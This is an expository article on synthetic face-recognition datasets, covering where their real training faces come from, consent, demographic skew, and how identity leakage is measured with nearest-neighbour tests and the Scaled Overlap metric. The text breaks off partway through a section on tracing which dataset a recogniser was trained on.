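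### Two ways in for real faces

Real faces enter this process through the generator's training images and through the recogniser that supplies the embeddings. The recogniser is easier to overlook because it produces no pictures. But it learned from photographs of real people what makes one face different from another, and an invented identity is a position in the space it learned. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, trace both sources for nine datasets:

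| Synthetic dataset | What the generator learned from | Real data that shape the identities |
|---|---|---|
| SynFace | FFHQ | FFHQ |
| SynMulti-PIE | FFHQ | FFHQ |
| IDiff-Face | FFHQ | MS1MV2 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | CASIA-WebFace |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | CASIA-WebFace |
| CemiFace | CASIA-WebFace | WebFace4M |
| DCFace | FFHQ, CASIA-WebFace | CASIA-WebFace, WebFace4M |
| HyperFace | FFHQ, CelebA, WebFace4M | MS1MV2, Glint360K, WebFace42M |
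| Digi2Real | FFHQ, CelebA, WebFace42M | 511 head scans |

IDiff-Face relies on many more real photographs than the 70,000 licensed Flickr portraits in FFHQ, which its generator was trained on. Its identities come from a recogniser trained on the 5.8 million images of MS1MV2, the cleaned copy of the dataset that Microsoft withdrew. That is about 80 pictures of people from Microsoft's celebrity list for every Flickr portrait. HyperFace relies on scraped pictures for both its generator and its identities. The generator was trained partly on CelebA and WebFace4M, a selection of 4.2 million images from WebFace260M, and the recognisers behind the identities were trained on even larger collections.

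IDNet and SFace2 define identities by labels instead of embeddings. Their generators were trained on CASIA-WebFace's pictures and actor labels, and a user generates images by choosing one of these labels at a time. Each synthetic person is therefore generated from a real person's label, and IDNet cannot contain more people than CASIA-WebFace.

Only SynFace and SynMulti-PIE depend on FFHQ alone, and even this is true only if one doesn't trace the training data too far back. Bae, Hewitt and colleagues (2022) write in *DigiFace-1M* that the generator behind SynFace took millions of real face images to train, apparently because they count the data used to build its components. A lineage table that covers only the last training run will omit this earlier data.

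Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues found a technical reason not to use FFHQ for everything, although doing so would let makers avoid the celebrity collections. They trained the same simple generator on FFHQ, a tenth of WebFace42M and all of WebFace42M, then had each version redraw 900 faces from their embeddings. The version trained on FFHQ produced the poorest likenesses. They attribute this to FFHQ's small number of images and people, and add that it has only one image per person, so a generator cannot learn from it how a face changes between photographs.

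### DigiFace-1M: 110,000 people from 511 scans

DigiFace-1M avoids both routes by rendering its faces with computer graphics software. It uses an earlier Microsoft system, built from 3D scans of the 511 people. Researchers used the scans to make a statistical model of how face shape varies, which can produce any number of new shapes. The software adds a skin texture, an eye colour and a hairstyle to each shape, and this combination is the identity.

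Pictures of the same invented person can differ in pose, expression, lighting, clothes, glasses and other details. The hairstyle normally stays the same because most people keep theirs, though its colour and thickness vary. The camera can move round to a full profile but usually stays near the front. Bae and colleagues rendered 72 pictures each of 10,000 invented people and five each of another 100,000, which took 300 graphics processors about ten days.

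Bae and colleagues rightly call the consent behind the scans a critical difference from faces made with GANs. The method also rules out the usual labelling errors, since each picture is rendered from a known identity. But it has no good way to show the same person at different ages, and the faces look like those in a video game. The researchers partly made up for the artificial look by blurring, distorting and recolouring the pictures during training to resemble imperfect photographs.

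### How Digi2Real makes the faces look real

George and Marcel (2024), in *Digi2Real*, tried to keep DigiFace's invented people and replace their artificial appearance. They work at Idiap, a Swiss research institute. Their method is easiest to follow with one invented woman:

1. DigiFace-1M supplies five rendered pictures of her.
2. An ArcFace recogniser turns each picture into an embedding. A program scales every embedding to length 1, which places it on a sphere.
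3. The program averages her embeddings into a prototype, μ, which stands for her typical face.
4. To get variety, the program picks points on the sphere between the prototype and the embedding of one of her pictures.
5. Arc2Face, the generator that Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues built, turns each point into a realistic image. It puts the embedding into a short text prompt in place of a word. CLIP, a model that encodes text and images, converts the prompt into the form that the image generator needs.
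6. The results still looked slightly artificial, so George and Marcel added a correction to CLIP's output: the average for FFHQ portraits minus the average for DigiFace pictures.
7. Software finds the face in each finished image and crops it.

The fourth step uses a formula for moving along the surface of a sphere:

v = [sin((1 − λ)θ) / sin θ] μ + [sin(λθ) / sin θ] e

Here e is the embedding of one picture, θ is the angle between e and μ, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0, v is the prototype μ, and if λ is 1, v is e. For example, if embeddings had only two numbers, μ = (1, 0) and e = (0.5, 0.866) would be 60° apart. With λ = 0.5, both fractions are 0.577, and v is (0.866, 0.5), which is 30° from each. George and Marcel had also tried starting from the individual pictures, but when these had extreme poses and expressions, the generated face became that of a different person.

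The woman's features come from people who agreed to a scan, but almost everything that makes her look real comes from people who did not. Arc2Face started from Stable Diffusion, which was trained on LAION-5B, a huge collection of captioned web images. It then trained the model on about 21 million images of a million people from WebFace42M, and then on FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution version of CelebA. For each person who consented to a scan, the training images from WebFace42M include nearly 2,000 people whom nobody had asked.

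Digi2Real's identities start as head scans, as the lineage table shows, but they also pass through a face recogniser trained on WebFace42M before becoming finished images. George and Marcel list both dependencies as limitations and note that many synthetic datasets share the second. Idiap releases the dataset for non-commercial research only, according to its page for the dataset, so a company could not use it in a product such as a door lock.

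*Synthetic to Authentic* (2024) describes a way to improve DigiFace's pictures with CodeFormer, an image enhancement program, without using a face recogniser. In George and Marcel's comparison, a recogniser trained on the original DigiFace pictures accepted 49.53% of true matches in a difficult test. Training on the CodeFormer-enhanced pictures raised this to 59.96%, and training on Digi2Real raised it to 75.80%. Most of the gain therefore came with Digi2Real's method, which relies on the scraped faces in WebFace42M. Some of it may be due to better selection, since George and Marcel also left out invented people who looked too much alike.

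Both teams suggest adding a small number of real photographs collected with consent. Bae and colleagues tested this with 120,000 images from MS1MV2, and George and Marcel with images of up to 2,000 people from WebFace260M. Accuracy rose considerably in both cases. The results help show how many consenting people a project might need, though both tests used scraped pictures rather than consented ones. Fewer pictures at different ages would be available for volunteers than for celebrities, unless the volunteers supplied their own.

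### Whether synthetic data gets around consent

Whitney and Norman (2024), in *Real Risks of Fake Data*, argue that synthetic data can help companies circumvent consent. Their main example is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, which can act against companies that deceive people about how they collect data. In several settlements, the FTC has made companies delete both the data and the models trained on it. A model may be a company's most valuable property, so losing it is a much stronger deterrent than a modest fine.

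To use this remedy, the FTC has to show that a company obtained people's data without proper consent and that particular models came from it. A company that trains on synthetic faces uses the output of a generator, perhaps somebody else's, which was itself trained on people's pictures. Nobody can establish whose pictures contributed unless every developer involved has kept records.

Whitney and Norman apply this to Rite Aid, an American drugstore chain whose face recognition system wrongly flagged customers from certain groups as likely criminals. The company had trained the system on footage from its shops without the customers' consent, but the FTC based its case on how unfairly the system treated people. Whitney and Norman think a case about the training data could have prevented the harm earlier. They argue that this chance to intervene earlier would not have existed if Rite Aid had trained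 on synthetic faces.

The argument is convincing about lost records but less so about the law. The FTC obtained these deletions through settlements, so no court has decided how far its power goes. Whitney and Norman write that a court confirmed IBM's breach of Illinois law over Diversity in Faces, but that case ended by agreement without a ruling on consent. Synthetic data also need not hide its origins, as the lineage table shows for datasets whose makers published enough detail.

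Critics also object to rendered faces, because the people whose scans are used in a commercial product become invisible and may not have foreseen its uses. This matters less for DigiFace-1M than for datasets based on scraped pictures. A company that scans 511 people can tell them what it plans to do, keep their signed consent forms, and ask them again if its plans change.

The best reply to Whitney and Norman is that a team can generate another million faces without photographing or scraping anyone else, and can share them without distributing more copies of real photographs. One of the two had followed similar reasoning in an earlier project, which tested face recognition on low-quality images like those from security cameras. Instead of collecting new faces, the project degraded images from CASIA-WebFace, partly because other researchers had already studied that dataset thoroughly. Whitney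 and Norman call such a choice "inherently political" and acknowledge that the people in the dataset never gave informed consent.

The reply holds for future collection, provided that the generated faces don't resemble real people too closely. It doesn't help the people already in the training data, whose pictures become more useful with each new generator. Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues conclude that training a generator like theirs requires a dataset with millions of faces. As long as that is true, the demand for synthetic faces also gives people a reason to keep distributing the largest scraped collections.

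*A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) suggests accepting that synthetic data "inherently depend on genuine prior knowledge" and focusing on making the original photographs hard to reconstruct. That would protect people's privacy, but a person can object to the use of her photograph even if nobody can recover it. DigiFace-1M shows that the knowledge can come from people who consented, although the resulting images are less realistic.

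Defenders of synthetic data also argue that it gives researchers more control. *GANDiff FR* (2025) points out that possible causes of error are hard to separate in real photographs. If a recogniser does worse on one group, the reason may be the faces themselves or the lighting and poses in that group's pictures. With a generator, a researcher can change the lighting without changing the face. She can also generate equal numbers of people from every group, whereas photographs collected from a list of film stars will not be balanced in this way.

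### Skew that a generator inherits

Generating equal numbers of faces from each racial group takes deliberate effort, because a generator tends to reproduce the mix of faces in its training data. According to Bae and colleagues, 84.5% of the faces in CASIA-WebFace are Caucasian, so a generator trained on it would tend to produce mostly Caucasian faces.

*Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) tested whether a generator only copies a racial imbalance in its training data or makes it worse. Online workers judged the race of the people in 1,000 pictures from FFHQ, and labelled 69% as white, 4% as Black and 27% as neither. The researchers also made three training sets of 12,000 FairFace pictures each, with 20%, 50% and 80% Black faces and the rest white. They trained a copy of StyleGAN2-ADA, a widely used GAN, on each set and had workers label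 1,000 faces from each copy.

In every case, the share of Black faces in the training data was within the margin of error of the share in the generated pictures. The same was true of a generator trained on FFHQ. With ordinary sampling, this GAN therefore reproduced the imbalance without noticeably increasing it. A sample of 1,000 with about 40 Black faces has a margin of error of more than a percentage point, so the comparison could have missed a small change. The labels are also based on how workers perceived strangers, and when the workers labelled pictures from FairFace, they agreed with its existing labels in only 76% of cases.

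### How sampling makes the skew worse

The result changed when the researchers used truncation, a common setting that trades variety for better-looking pictures. The generator represents each face internally by a list of numbers w, and truncation moves this list towards the average w̄ of all faces:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

With ψ = 1, the faces are unchanged. With ψ = 0.5, every face moves halfway to the average, and with ψ = 0, the generator produces the same average face every time. A face that differs from the majority is far from the average, so it loses more of what makes it different.

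For the generator trained on FFHQ, the share of Black faces fell from 4% with no truncation to 0% at ψ = 0.5. To follow the change in smaller steps, the researchers trained a program to classify race and applied it to 10,000 pictures at each of eleven settings. The share of white faces rose as truncation increased. With the training set that was 80% Black, the share of Black faces rose instead. Truncation thus amplifies the majority in the training data. A user would need to know about this setting to correct the imbalance, but the label "trained on FFHQ" does not reveal it.

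Makers have an incentive to truncate because the workers rated images with more truncation as higher quality. The workers also rated pictures of white people above pictures of Black people, whether the pictures were real or generated. Keeping only the images that people rate highest could therefore increase the imbalance again.

Maluleke and colleagues studied only GANs, but most new datasets come from diffusion models. Mi and colleagues report a related problem in diffusion models. They computed the average face of several synthetic datasets and found that each leaned towards a particular look compared with real data. Their remedy, SteerFace, slightly rotates the identity embedding by an adaptive amount during training, so that the generator relies less on that look. Their result is evidence that diffusion models narrow the range of faces, but it doesn't show which groups lose the most variety,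 because they did not frame the problem as one of race.

### Different labels on similar faces

Rendered faces can also be less varied than they appear. Whitney and Norman note that the 511 scans behind Microsoft's rendering system included only 30 Black men, and even fewer Black women or Indian and Arab people of either sex. The software can produce thousands of Black men from these scans by changing their hair, clothes and expressions, but their face shapes all derive from a small group. Whitney and Norman call this diversity-washing, which means answering criticism of a dataset with superficial variety.

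George and Marcel found something similar. They had expected training on more invented people to improve accuracy, but on the most difficult tests it fell when they used more than 10,000. When they looked at the pictures, they found that some of DigiFace's supposedly different people had nearly the same face with another skin tone or different accessories. Counting skin tones would make these faces look diverse, but they are contradictory examples for a recogniser, which has to learn that two almost identical faces belong to different people.

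The software may not even deliver balanced labels. In an earlier project, one of the two authors used a commercial program from Synthesis AI and set race to be chosen at random, but the program returned mostly white men and women. It chose only among the options its developers had built, which included few or no variants for Asian people, Middle Eastern people and Black women. A user who checked only the balance of men and women would have missed the problem.

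### Accuracy across four groups

Borsukiewicz and colleagues compiled results for the four groups in Racial Faces in the Wild. All the recognisers have the same architecture, but the scores come from several studies:

| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebFace4M (real) | 97.63% | 97.10% | 98.98% | 97.72% |
| VariFace (synthetic) | 93.63% | 91.80% | 95.90% | 93.32% |
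| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 88.35% | 86.32% | 94.20% | 89.12% |
| DCFace (synthetic) | 80.73% | 84.03% | 89.50% | 87.20% |
| Digi2Real (synthetic) | 80.67% | 79.95% | 85.33% | 81.40% |
| IDiff-Face (synthetic) | 75.23% | 79.87% | 85.20% | 80.68% |
| DigiFace-1M (synthetic) | 65.55% | 69.60% | 72.58% | 70.00% |

Every recogniser did best on the Caucasian group. Borsukiewicz and colleagues observe that recognisers trained on real faces did worst on the Asian group, while those trained on synthetic faces usually did worst on the African group. They name VariFace as the only synthetic exception, but Digi2Real is another.

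Whether the table shows a generator amplifying skew depends on how the disadvantage is measured. DCFace's generator learned partly from CASIA-WebFace, and the gap between the Caucasian and African groups is 8.8 points with DCFace, compared with 5.9 with CASIA-WebFace. But DCFace also produces more errors for every group. The recogniser trained on it was wrong 1.8 times as often for the African group as for the Caucasian group, compared with 2.0 times for the one trained on CASIA-WebFace. To separate inherited from amplified skew, a researcher would have to compare the faces in DCFace with those its generator learned from, as Maluleke and colleagues did for GANs.

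Similar caution applies to the small accuracy gaps between groups for DigiFace-1M and Digi2Real. George and Marcel report that accuracy varied less between groups with Digi2Real than with several other synthetic datasets. This is a real advantage over a dataset of similar accuracy, such as IDiff-Face. For DigiFace-1M, the gap is small partly because the recogniser does badly on all four groups, and scores that are only a little above chance cannot differ much.

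VariFace is the best evidence that deliberate demographic balance works. Its makers first generated a balanced set of identities and then trained the generator to account for race and gender. The recogniser trained on VariFace beat the one trained on CASIA-WebFace in all four groups, by more than five points in the African and Asian groups and by less than two in the Caucasian group. The makers have not released the dataset, so other researchers cannot check whether the balance or some other feature of the method produced this result.

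### SynthFaces and the limits of balance

Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026) made demographic balance the main aim of *SynthFaces*. They trained a small model to produce new embeddings for a requested combination of age, race and gender, and used Arc2Face to generate faces from them. After filtering, they used other image generators to place the invented people in everyday scenes. The dataset has 150,000 captioned images, about ten per person.

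To measure balance, the researchers used the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the actual shares of the groups and equal shares:

KL = Σ pᵢ ln(K pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of group i and K is the number of groups. Two groups of equal size give 0, while a split of 90% to 10% gives about 0.37. Averaged over age, race and gender, the figure was 0.449 for FFHQ, 0.49 for HyperFace and 0.048 for SynthFaces. The labels came from a program trained on FairFace, so the balance is only as good as that program's guesses about people's race and age.

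Karpukhin and colleagues also tested whether asking an ordinary image generator for people of different groups would give the same result. They used Flux.2, a recent text-to-image model, to produce 1,000 faces from a general prompt and 1,000 from prompts that went through the groups in turn. The group prompts reduced the imbalance in the labels from 0.891 to 0.101, but they also made the faces more alike. The average distance between each face's embedding and the nearest other one fell from 0.257 to 0.201. The team's own method scored 0.037 for imbalance and 0.751 for distance.

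Even so, that method had trouble with rare faces. Among the 28,000 identities it first produced, the researchers found many near-duplicates, concentrated in combinations of race and age that were especially rare in the training data. A model trained on few such people has less variation to draw on, so it repeats itself when it has to produce as many of them as of everyone else. Group totals do not show this skew. The team removed the closest matches and defective pictures, leaving about 15,000 identities. This made the dataset somewhat less balanced, and the figure for age rose from almost zero to 0.12.

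The dataset's effect on recognisers is promising but harder to judge. The researchers set each recogniser to wrongly match one in 1,000 pairs of strangers, then divided the share of true matches it missed in the worst-served racial group by the share it missed overall. A value of 1 would mean equal miss rates across groups. The average over five standard benchmarks was 1.10 for a recogniser trained on faces from their method, 1.28 for HyperFace and 1.53 for Vec2Face. The paper reports a 40% improvement over Vec2Face, but these figures give 28%.

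The SynthFaces recogniser also had a larger network than the Vec2Face one, so balance may not explain the whole difference. The ratio doesn't measure overall accuracy. A system that missed half of the true matches in every group would get a perfect 1, and the SynthFaces recogniser was less accurate overall.

SynthFaces depends on real people in the same two ways as other synthetic datasets. The model that produces its identities learned from about 50,000 embeddings of real faces, including faces from FFHQ, and Arc2Face was trained on WebFace42M. Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge that groups with few people in Arc2Face's training data may come out less varied or less lifelike. Generating more images cannot supply faces that the generator never learned, so someone would have to photograph more people from those groups, and could ask for their consent first.

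## Whether real people can be recognised in synthetic faces

A generator trained on photographs can produce a synthetic face that resembles someone in them closely enough to count as that person, which researchers call identity leakage. When this happens, a dataset published as a collection of invented people also distributes new pictures of someone who never agreed to be in it. Leakage is hard to measure because almost every face resembles somebody in a large enough group of people.

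### The nearest-neighbour test

The usual test searches a real dataset for the closest match to each synthetic face:

1. A face recogniser computes an embedding for every synthetic image and every real one.
2. The researchers choose a false match rate and find the similarity threshold that produces it on pairs of strangers from a benchmark.
3. For each synthetic image, a program finds the nearest neighbour, which is the real image with the most similar embedding.
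4. The researchers report the share of synthetic images whose nearest neighbour lies above the threshold.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues set their match threshold at a false match rate of one in 1,000, following the guidelines for automated border gates from Frontex, the EU's border agency. A synthetic face that scores above this threshold when compared with a real person would pass for that person at a gate with the same setting.

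In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) applied a version of this test to six datasets: DCFace, GANDiffFace, IDNet, SFace and two versions of IDiff-Face. They compared every synthetic image with every image in the generator's training data. DCFace and its training set, CASIA-WebFace, have about half a million images each, which makes roughly 250 billion pairs. They then looked at the 1,500 most similar pairs for each dataset.

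Almost every synthetic image had a real counterpart that the recogniser accepted as the same person, even with a threshold that wrongly accepts only one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel did not treat all of these matches as leaks, because many of the top pairs were unconvincing. Some showed young children, whom recognisers and human observers easily confuse. In others, the synthetic image contained no face, or the two faces looked like different people. They excluded these pairs and counted a pair as a leak only if several observers all agreed that it was one.

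They still found leaks in all six datasets. Some synthetic images were slightly altered versions of a training photograph, while others showed what seemed to be the same person in a new pose or light. DCFace's makers had already removed faces that were too similar to the training data, but the observers still found leaks among its 100 closest pairs. A search through 250 billion pairs will also turn up strangers who happen to look alike, but coincidence is unlikely to explain a near-copy of a photograph. The study is therefore good evidence that leaks exist, but it does not show how common they are. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel say they could not derive a reliable figure from the similarity scores.

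In their 2025 review, Borsukiewicz and colleagues ran a similar search on more datasets, using one recogniser and CASIA-WebFace as the only real dataset. Most synthetic images were not very close to any real one. After looking at the closest pairs, the reviewers suspected leakage in Vec2Face, IDiff-Face and IDNet. Other close pairs were more informative about the recogniser than about the generator. For DigiFace-1M and MorphFace, the top matches involved deformed faces. One photograph of someone in a face mask was among the closest matches for seven datasets.

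GANDiffFace had many close matches in CASIA-WebFace, although its makers had not used that dataset. The reviewers suspected this was because some people appear in several real datasets. That is plausible, but it can't explain what they found when they repeated the search with more recognisers.

### Matches in datasets the generator never used

In October 2026 Borsukiewicz and colleagues compared nine synthetic datasets with four real ones, using five recognisers. Here is a selection of their results, as the share of synthetic images above the threshold:

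| Synthetic dataset | Real dataset | Used to make it? | IResNet18 | TransFace | EdgeFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperFace | CelebA | Yes | 0.3% | 57.4% | 97.4% |
| SynFace | CelebA | No | 0.5% | 87.2% | 99.1% |
| SynFace | FFHQ | Yes | 9.1% | 98.7% | 100% |
| SynFace | CASIA-WebFace | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SynFace | WebFace4M | No | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DCFace | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |

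The share of HyperFace images counted as leaks from CelebA ranged from almost none to almost all, depending on which of three recognisers was used, even though all three had the same nominal false match rate. A dataset maker who wanted a reassuring figure could report only the one from IResNet18.

SynFace's generator was trained on FFHQ, yet the test found more leakage from CASIA-WebFace and WebFace4M, which were not used to make it, than from FFHQ. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call such results phantom leakage. Some of the unused datasets in their study do share people with the used ones. Digi2Real, for instance, depends on WebFace42M, which probably contains many of the actors in CASIA-WebFace. But a few celebrities among FFHQ's Flickr portraits could not account for every face in SynFace.

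### Why a huge dataset always holds a near match

The false match rate applies to one comparison, and the test makes hundreds of thousands for each synthetic face. If a phone accepts one stranger in 1,000, its owner has little to fear from a single thief, but a whole stadium of people trying to unlock it would probably succeed many times over. For a face that belongs to nobody, the expected number of false matches is

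expected matches = N × FMR

where N is the number of real images. CASIA-WebFace has 494,414 images, so at a rate of one in 1,000 an entirely invented face should match about 494 of them. Even at the stricter rate that Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel used, it should match about 49. The chance of at least one match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N if the comparisons are independent. That is already 63% with 1,000 images and practically 100% with half a million.

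Real people also match one another in this way. Borsukiewicz and colleagues looked for the closest picture of a different person for each image in CASIA-WebFace. Measured with EdgeFace, these pairs were more similar than the pairs of CemiFace images and their nearest actors, and both groups lay above the threshold. The standard test would therefore count nearly every actor in the dataset as leaked from another actor.

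The calculation is only a rough guide, because it assumes that a threshold set on one collection gives the same false match rate on another. The researchers set their threshold on pairs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. CelebA has 202,599 images, so by this calculation an invented face should match about 200 of them, yet IResNet18 found a match for only 0.3% of HyperFace. The threshold was evidently much stricter for CelebA than its nominal rate suggests, possibly because the pictures differ in cropping or quality, so choosing a lower false match rate would not be enough to fix the test.

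### Scaled Overlap

The test lacks a baseline showing how similar real strangers' faces are. *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2020) had proposed such a baseline for generators of any kind. The researcher holds back some real data from training and checks whether the generated samples lie closer to the training data than the held-back samples do. But the makers of face generators usually train on every picture they have, which leaves no held-back pictures for the comparison.

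Borsukiewicz and colleagues get round this by using the real dataset as its own baseline. For each real image, they find the most similar image of a different person in the same dataset. For each synthetic image, they find the most similar real image. They average the similarities over five recognisers to reduce the influence of any one model's mistakes, and then compute what they call Scaled Overlap:

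SO = 100 × ∫ f_S(x) F_R(x) dx

Here f_S(x) describes how often the nearest-neighbour similarity of a synthetic image is x, and F_R(x) is the share of real images whose nearest stranger has a similarity of at most x. The integral runs from −1 to 1. SO is the percentage of cases in which a randomly chosen synthetic image is closer to its nearest real face than a randomly chosen real image is to its nearest stranger.

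Suppose a dataset has three real images whose similarities to their nearest strangers are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and three synthetic images have similarities to their nearest real faces of 0.35, 0.45 and 0.55. Of the three real values, 0.35 is higher than one, 0.45 is higher than two and 0.55 is higher than all three. That makes six wins in nine comparisons, so SO is about 67. If the synthetic values were also 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, and a tie counted as half a win, SO would be exactly 50. The standard test with a threshold of 0.25 would give 100% leakage in both cases.

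A value of 50 means that synthetic faces are as close to real people as real strangers are to each other. Above 50, the synthetic faces tend to be closer, which Borsukiewicz and colleagues treat as evidence of leakage. They also compute SO for whole identities by averaging the embeddings of all of each person's pictures and comparing these averages instead of single images.

| Synthetic dataset | Real dataset | Used to make it? | SO for single images | SO for identities |
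|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Yes | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | No | 26.8 | 47.6 |
| DCFace | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 20.4 | 43.4 |
| IDiff-Face | FFHQ | Yes | 21.3 | 38.8 |
| SynFace | CASIA-WebFace | No | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| HyperFace | CelebA | Yes | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Only CemiFace, SFace2 and IDNet score above 50, each against a real dataset used to make it. The false signs of leakage no longer appear, and SynFace now scores 20.8 against CASIA-WebFace. Of the three datasets suspected in the 2025 review, IDNet remains suspect, IDiff-Face stays below 50, and Vec2Face was not included in the new study.

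In SFace2 and IDNet, a synthetic person is closer to real people than real people are to each other, even when the comparison uses the tenth-nearest neighbour instead of the nearest. This is not surprising, since each synthetic person in these datasets started from the label of one actor. In most other synthetic datasets, a single image seems to mix the features of several people, since its ten closest real images usually belong to six to eight different people.

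### The real photographs inside CemiFace

*CemiFace* (Sun, Patras and colleagues, 2024) has by far the highest score because it generates each invented person from one real photograph in WebFace4M. A recogniser turns the photograph into an embedding, and the generator draws 50 new faces from it. A setting, m, specifies how similar these faces should be to the photograph, from 1 for almost the same face down to −1. Sun and colleagues chose 0 because faces generated with this value trained the most accurate recognisers. The new faces still had an average similarity of about 0.29 to the photograph.

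CemiFace's generator was trained on CASIA-WebFace, but its starting photographs came from WebFace4M. Its identity score is 44.4 against CASIA-WebFace and 93.3 against WebFace4M. More identities therefore leaked from WebFace4M than from the generator's training data, where earlier studies had looked.

Borsukiewicz and colleagues also found that five of the 55 images of each person in CemiFace are copies of the real starting photograph. Users of this synthetic dataset therefore receive 50,000 real photographs of about 10,000 people whose consent nobody sought. Sun and colleagues openly describe adding five repeated starting images per person, a method they took from DCFace. But DCFace's starting images are generated, so repeating them does not copy anyone's photograph. The 2025 review had reported the identical files in CemiFace and attributed them to label noise.

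Removing the copies lowers the score for single images from 53.7 to 49, about what one would expect for real strangers. The score for identities only falls from 93.3 to 89. A single picture can thus look like a stranger while the set it belongs to points to a real person. The reason is probably that pose, lighting and expression vary from picture to picture and partly cancel out when the embeddings are averaged, whereas every picture keeps some likeness to the starting photograph. If n pictures have an average similarity s to the photograph and an average similarity t to each other, the similarity of their average to the photograph is

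s / √(1/n + (1 − 1/n)t)

For CemiFace, s is about 0.29, and the 2025 review measured t at about 0.30, so the result for 50 pictures is about 0.51. This figure is approximate because s and t come from different recognisers, but it shows how a weak likeness in each picture can become a strong one in the set.

Sun and colleagues could have avoided most of this with little loss of accuracy. When they started from the generated faces that DCFace uses, the resulting recognisers averaged 91.49% on the five usual benchmarks, against 91.64% with real photographs. Starting from rendered DigiFace-1M faces gave 90.67%. They avoided training on FFHQ because its terms rule out face recognition, but that restriction, meant to protect the people in FFHQ, did not protect those in WebFace4M.

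### What an average can hide

Scaled Overlap describes a whole dataset, so it can miss a small number of serious leaks. Borsukiewicz and colleagues checked their measure by mixing real photographs into HyperFace, and the score rose in a straight line:

SO = (1 − p) × SO_synth + p × SO_leak

where p is the share of real photographs, SO_synth is the score of the synthetic images and SO_leak that of the real ones. The formula makes a straight line inevitable. It also shows how much a dataset can contain before it fails. HyperFace scores 14.7 for single images against WebFace4M. If one image in ten were a photograph of someone in WebFace4M, and each of these got the maximum score of 100, the total would be about 23. More than 40% of the images would have to be real photographs before the score reached 50.

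A low score is therefore weak evidence that a dataset is safe. It may also mean that the faces are unrealistic, since a recogniser can place distorted or artificial faces far from all real ones even if a human would recognise somebody in them. Errors in the real dataset also lower the score. If the same actor appears under two labels, he is counted as two different people, which makes real strangers seem closer than they are. For this reason Borsukiewicz and colleagues suggest a limit slightly below 50. They still recommend checking the closest pairs by eye to find individual leaks.

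A score below 50 is also weak evidence of which real dataset a generator used. IDiff-Face scores higher against WebFace4M (47.6), which its makers did not use, than against FFHQ (38.8), which they did.

Researchers working with other kinds of synthetic data have had the same difficulties. Makers of synthetic tables, such as artificial census or medical records, often report the distance from each synthetic record to the closest real one. *Systematic Assessment of Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) objects that averages of these distances do not show that every individual is protected, and that they exaggerate the risk when real records lie close together. *Data-Copying in Generative Models* (2023) uses a simple artificial dataset to show that an overall average can hide copying in a few places.

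*The DCR Delusion* (2025) finds no clear relation between these distances and the success of membership inference attacks, which try to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. A synthetic record can reproduce one person's unique value in a single column but differ in all the others, so the distance looks safe. A synthetic face could in principle reproduce a person's unusual scar, which an embedding may barely register, though the study did not test faces.

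Karpukhin and colleagues still use an average distance to support the claim that their SynthFaces dataset is private. The average distance between their generated embeddings and the nearest real ones is 0.741, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.26. They call such embeddings almost unrelated, but a reader can't judge this without knowing how close the embeddings of different real people come in the same data. The check also covers only the training data of their identity model, and apparently not that of Arc2Face, which generated the face images.

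### An audit with photographs held back

Developers who still have the original photographs can do better, as a medical project shows. In *FaceKit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a generator of faces with the typical features of 50 rare genetic diseases. They trained it on photographs of patients, many of them children, so a leak could reveal both a patient's face and diagnosis.

The audit used a second generator, trained on 3,602 images of 2,547 patients, with 957 images of 661 other patients held back. It compared each synthetic face only with training images of patients who had the same disease, since people with the same syndrome can look alike. The threshold was set so that 1% of the held-back photographs counted as matches. The generator was not trained on these photographs, so the 1% reflects natural resemblance rather than leaks. Three recognisers flagged 0.17%, 0.13% and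 0.15% of the 4,746 synthetic faces.

This is much stronger evidence than a nearest-neighbour count without a baseline. The three recognisers agreed closely, and their weakness with children's faces affected real and synthetic images alike. By this measure, a generated face was less likely than a photograph of another patient with the same disease to resemble a patient in the training data.

Some doubt remains, partly because the generator that Chen and colleagues distribute was trained on all 4,559 images, so they infer its safety from a similar model. Four of the diseases had only 13 to 19 patients in the training set, too few to rule out leakage for those diseases, and people with a very rare disease are probably the easiest to identify. In general appearance, such as texture and lighting, the synthetic images were closer to the training photographs than the held-back photographs were.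 Chen and colleagues also state that a better recogniser or a stronger attack might find leaks that theirs missed.

### Tracing a recogniser to its training data

A different kind of test is to work out which dataset a finished face recogniser was trained on. In *Have I Seen You?*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) trained 11 recognisers, each on a different synthetic dataset, and tried to identify each dataset from the recogniser's behaviour alone. They also tried to identify the real dataset behind each synthetic one.

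Since training pushes different people's embeddings apart, a recogniser should separate strangers best in the data it trained on. For each candidate dataset, the researchers take 500 people, average their embeddings, and measure how similar another 500 people from the same dataset are to that average. They then compare the result x with those of the other candidates:

z = 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

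The median is calculated from the other candidates' results, and MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures how far those results typically lie from the median. If the median is 0.10, the MAD is 0.02 and the result for one dataset is 0.02, then z is about −2.7. The candidate with the lowest z is the most likely training set.

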